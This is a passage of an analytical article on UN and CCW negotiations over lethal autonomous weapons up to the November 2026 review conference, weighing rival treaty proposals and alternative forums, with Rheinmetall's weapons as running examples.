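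The best precedent is resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in April 2004. A few months earlier, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution bars every state from helping terrorists and other non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to pass and enforce laws that keep the materials away from these groups. It bound even countries that had never signed the relevant treaties, and their parliaments did not have to ratify it.

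A version of resolution 1540 for autonomous weapons could be useful, because such weapons are much easier to obtain than a nuclear bomb. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against AI risks, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that criminals and other non-state groups can buy or build some of them. But resolution 1540 passed because it did not restrict the permanent members' own arsenals. A resolution that required armies to keep a human in the loop would restrict those members, and Russia and the United States both oppose new binding rules. If Papperger is thinking of Russia as the enemy, Russia could veto such a resolution, which is the only kind of UN decision that could bind it without its consent.

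### Twelve years in Geneva

Most of the work on a treaty has taken place under the CCW, the UN convention that includes the ban on blinding lasers. Members add protocols on particular weapons to the convention, and one on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The convention did produce a protocol in 2003, but it concerns clearing up unexploded shells and bombs.

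The convention's parties agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, and three meetings followed between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts has met since 2017. It works by consensus, so in practice any one government can block a decision. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

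Attempts to turn the principles into rules soon divided the group. In 2021 the convention's parties agreed only to keep talking, after Russia, India and the United States questioned the need for a treaty, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021). In 2022 the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada proposed a list of principles and good practices, while others, led by countries such as Argentina, Costa Rica and the Philippines, proposed a path to a binding protocol. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, keeps both sides' papers.

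In 2023 the parties agreed on wording that suited both camps, telling the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group's Dutch chair then led three years of work on a draft. In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft good enough to start negotiating. Moyes (2025) reported in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that France, Germany and twelve other NATO members signed the statement and Britain did not. A year later, more than 70 states supported negotiations on that basis.

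The experts adopted their final report by consensus in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls it "significantly watered down". It still settled more than any earlier text. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) summarises its main points. The report covers lethal weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, but leaves out cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack determines the specific target and the moment of attack. It says armies should use such weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the kinds of target, the duration and the area, and be able to stop the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias.

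By that definition the FV-014, as Rheinmetall describes it, is not a lethal autonomous weapon, because its operator approves each target. SMArt 155 is one, since the gunners don't choose which tank the shell hits. But it would comply with the text fairly easily, because it searches a small area for a short time. Although nobody can call the shell back, the text requires that ability only "where feasible".

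### Ban some, restrict the rest

The most popular treaty design has two tiers, banning some autonomous weapons and restricting how armies use the others. Governments and campaigners agree on this structure much more than on which weapons belong in each tier.

The Red Cross (ICRC) proposed precise rules in 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't sufficiently predict and those designed or used to attack people. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, with limits on the time, the area and the number of strikes. Armies could use them only where no civilians are present, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene.

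Rheinmetall could probably keep selling most of its defensive products under those rules. StrikeShield attacks only rockets, and its crew can switch it off. If a mine-like RV-008 reacted only to armoured vehicles, the rules might allow it to wait on an empty road for an hour, but probably not for a week.

The Red Cross proposal would also let a machine choose a crewed tank as a target without anyone's approval. Papperger's sentence rules that out if he means it strictly.

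France and Germany, with Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, proposed a structure for recommendations in a paper archived by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2022). It also had two tiers, but the first covered only weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Generals don't want weapons they can't control, so banning these would not deprive armies of anything they want, and nearly all the useful restrictions would have to come from the second tier.

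China's 2022 proposal was narrower still. It would ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features. Two of these are that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts and that it learns on its own to do more than people expect. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch. That would let China support a ban in principle while developing almost any weapon it is likely to want.

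### The case for existing law

Governments that oppose a treaty argue that existing law already covers these weapons. The laws of war apply to every weapon, including those invented after the law was written. An attacker must distinguish civilians from fighters, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions. A commander who sends a drone that can't tell a bus from a troop carrier into a busy town already breaks the law. If the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia served no military purpose, attacking it was illegal whether a pilot or a program selected the propane tanks as the target.

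Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires the protocol's parties to determine, before using a new weapon, whether it would be unlawful. The campaign group Article 36 takes its name from this provision.

The United States set out its objections in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. American diplomats wrote that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. They preferred a non-binding text because governments can revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. The point about technology has some force, since diplomats who defined autonomous weapons in 2014 are unlikely to have been thinking of a $100 hobbyist's computer.

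In a 2024 submission to the UN, Japan said it has no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons without any human involvement, but wanted "effective rules" rather than binding ones. It argued that rules would be effective only if all the countries concerned took part, including those with advanced technology. If Japan joined a treaty and its neighbours China, Russia and North Korea did not, Japan would be under a legal limit that did not apply to them.

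### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules don't settle what an army may do with a machine that picks its own targets. Suppose a commander wants to release a drone that attacks any military lorry it recognises. One legal adviser might let it search for 20 minutes on a road closed to civilians, and another for six hours over a whole district. Both can say they took "feasible precautions", and nobody will know which was right until the drone hits a bus. A treaty could set a maximum time, which a soldier can apply without legal training and an investigator can check.

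Governments have made specific rules for this reason before. In the 1980s, lawyers could already argue that blinding soldiers with lasers caused unnecessary suffering, which the laws of war prohibit, but others disputed this. The 1995 protocol settled the question for its members. Article 36 reviews can't do the same, because each government conducts its own, usually in secret, and the United States never joined the 1977 protocol that requires them.

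Responsibility is also hard to assign. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If a properly trained soldier releases a drone and it attacks a school bus for reasons its programmers can't explain, a prosecutor may have nobody to charge. Opponents of a treaty answer that responsibility stays with the commander, and the September report agrees that it can't pass to a machine. But the principle that somebody is responsible doesn't provide the evidence needed to convict a particular person. The Red Cross's ban on unpredictable weapons would make it an offence to use the drone at all.

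The last argument applies even if the machines never make a mistake. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Existing law does not explicitly require a human to take the final decision, so it would arguably let software fire if it became as good as a careful soldier at telling civilians from fighters. Anyone who thinks, like Papperger, that a human should decide as a matter of ethics therefore needs a new rule to require it.

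The American argument about precision is a good reason not to ban every weapon with some autonomy, but a weak objection to the two-tier proposal, which would allow precise weapons and limit where and for how long they search. The argument about speed is also weaker than it looks, because the United States wanted until the end of 2029 to write the first version of its non-binding text, which is more time than the treaty's supporters wanted for a binding one.

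Japan's objection is harder to answer. Rules could still protect civilians from the armies that accept them, and might gradually make the weapons less respectable elsewhere. But Papperger's argument is about an enemy who shows no restraint, and both he and the Japanese government want a rule that includes the dangerous countries. They differ on whether to write the rule first or persuade those countries first.

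### The rival proposals of autumn 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, planned for 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide what would follow the experts' report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees, proposed 2028 instead, and his draft attracted majority support.

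| Mandate | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Binding protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | "Instrument" of undecided status | 2028 | 10 a year |

By the middle of the week, 98 of the convention's 128 parties, or roughly three in four, supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold's figure of 130 supporters is higher because it includes countries outside the convention.

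France's "hybrid document" and Germany's "international instrument" lay somewhere between the American position and support for binding rules. South Korea, Japan and Israel were among those resisting binding rules, two EU diplomats told Politico, as Stanciuc reports. Germany's position disappointed campaigners because it had once called for a worldwide ban and in 2025 had declared itself ready to negotiate. The position is still consistent with the 2025 declaration, whose text (UNODA, 2025) refers to negotiating "an instrument" but does not require it to be binding.

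Germany may have reasoned that a softer text with the United States would be worth more than a protocol without it. If so, its diplomats shared Papperger's concern but drew a more cautious conclusion. China's abstention in the October vote left it free to support or oppose a treaty, and under its 2022 proposal it could join one if the definition were narrow enough.

### Five days and a night in November

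Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, according to 日本時事新聞's account of the final document. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, and the other delegates continued informally to get around the veto.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text draft by draft. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark wording that somebody disputes. "Consider and formulate" stood beside "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" beside "protocol". After that the text became weaker in steps:

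1. On Friday afternoon, negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, since the convention is itself a framework.
2. Negotiations on a plain "protocol".
3. An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol".
4. An instrument with binding and non-binding elements, without the presumption.
5. At about 2:00 on Saturday, a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
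6. At about 3:30, a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions.

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the fifth version, although by then nothing in it required a binding result. The head of its delegation reportedly claimed that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. That may have been true, or it may have been a way to refuse without discussing the reasons. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries wanting a treaty gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the result at 4:30.

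Under the final decision, the experts are "to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They are to examine how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help armies follow it, and whether it needs developing. Stanciuc, citing Politico, reports that the decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument. But 日本時事新聞, which used the adopted text, reports that the experts must recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The document therefore leaves the question of a binding protocol for 2028.

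The experts will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. Ten days of meetings cost an estimated $348,700, roughly a thousandth of the value of Germany's first order for the FV-014.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted it could be seen as a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The Red Cross regretted it. Campaigners told NPR it was a "nothing burger".

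The parties made some progress. The experts' new mandate gives them two years to write the document itself, while the last one gave them three years to collect elements for it. The parties also formally endorsed the September report. But Russia and the United States can each still veto both the text and its legal status.

They could have done so under the majority's proposal as well. The CCW adopts protocols by consensus, so Russia could have negotiated until 2028 and then refused. The word "negotiate" would have committed the parties to seek an agreement and made a refusal more embarrassing, but it wouldn't have removed the veto. The campaigners therefore lost less than they felt they had at 4:30 in the morning, because the consensus rule is a bigger obstacle than the choice of verb.

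### Waiting for 2028

If the parties adopt a binding protocol in 2028, it will enter into force six months after twenty of them have accepted it. The blinding laser protocol took almost three years to take effect. At that pace, a rule on autonomous weapons would apply from about 2031, and only to countries that chose to join. The laser protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, 17 fewer than the convention.

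This route's great advantage for Papperger's purpose is that the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine all take part. Any protocol it produced would therefore have at least the tacit consent of the armies that matter most, but for the same reason it would probably contain little that they dislike. A non-binding text is more likely than a protocol. It might still help NATO members agree on common limits for joint operations, but it would not legally bind an enemy.

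The convention also has a less familiar procedure, Article 8, under which any party can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General. If a majority of the parties agrees, which means at least 65, the Secretary-General calls a conference open to all states, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out. The campaign has 98 supporters, enough for that majority. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt protocols in the same way as the original convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia would no doubt insist on consensus, so supporters could start negotiations over its objection but might not be able to adopt a protocol.

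### A treaty outside the convention

The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) demands that governments "take the issue elsewhere". They have done so twice after similar failures. In 1996 the CCW produced only weak restrictions on landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, which they finished the next year. In 2006 the CCW's parties declined to negotiate on cluster munitions. Norway started separate talks a few months later, and governments agreed on a ban in May 2008.

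Negotiators finished both treaties quickly because countries that opposed a ban could not veto the text. But the United States, Russia and China have joined neither, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war. Several of Russia's neighbours have since left the landmine treaty. Even so, production of the banned weapons has fallen, and many banks refuse to finance companies that make them.

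The seven countries that proposed the one-year deadline would probably join such a treaty, along with much of Latin America and Africa. It is uncertain whether Germany would join, which matters for Rheinmetall. Germany, France and Britain joined both earlier bans, but in November 2026 none of them was pressing for a binding protocol. If Germany joined, the treaty would bind Rheinmetall and the Bundeswehr but not the Russian army, which is close to the situation Papperger wanted to avoid. German officers would also need rules for fighting alongside Americans whose weapons the treaty prohibited. The cluster munitions treaty has an article on this problem.

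That may be an acceptable bargain for a government whose main aim is to protect civilians from its own and its allies' weapons, but it makes little sense as a way to restrain the enemy.

### A mandate from the General Assembly

The General Assembly can call its own conference and let it decide by majority vote. The 2017 ban on nuclear weapons came about this way. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, is a more encouraging example. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a conference that required consensus. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a week later with more than 150 votes. China abstained then but joined in 2020.

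Something similar could happen here. The 163 votes of October 2026 were far more than a majority, but some of those governments would hesitate if the next resolution asked for a binding treaty. A UN conference would have more authority than a meeting of volunteers, and countries outside the CCW could take part from the start. The United States, Russia and China could attend, try to soften the text and then decline to join the treaty.

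China's change of mind about the Arms Trade Treaty suggests that their absence needn't be permanent. But that treaty let China keep selling weapons as long as it checked where they were going, while a rule on who fires them would affect how its army fights. For the first years at least, a treaty negotiated in New York would bind about the same countries as one negotiated in any other forum where no country has a veto, and Russia would be unlikely to join.

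### Promises between leaders

Presidents can bypass all these procedures. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the same day that negotiators in Geneva added many square brackets, which mark disputed wording, to their draft. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two presidents agreed on human involvement only in the launch of major operations, so American diplomats could resist binding rules on target selection that same week without contradicting the agreement.

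A promise of this kind doesn't need ratification, a definition acceptable to 128 governments or the consent of countries that aren't involved. It can also include the enemy that matters most to the side making it. For example, if the American and Chinese armies agreed to have a person approve every strike on a crewed ship or aircraft, an accidental clash near Taiwan would become less likely within weeks, while a CCW protocol might take until 2031.

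But such a promise applies only to the governments that make it, and it isn't legally binding. A later government can abandon it without notice. It would cover the Chinese army but not the Russian one, which most of Rheinmetall's customers are preparing to fight. For them, the equivalent would be a promise between the American, Russian and European governments, but Russia's diplomats had just spent a week in Geneva refusing to accept the word "negotiate".
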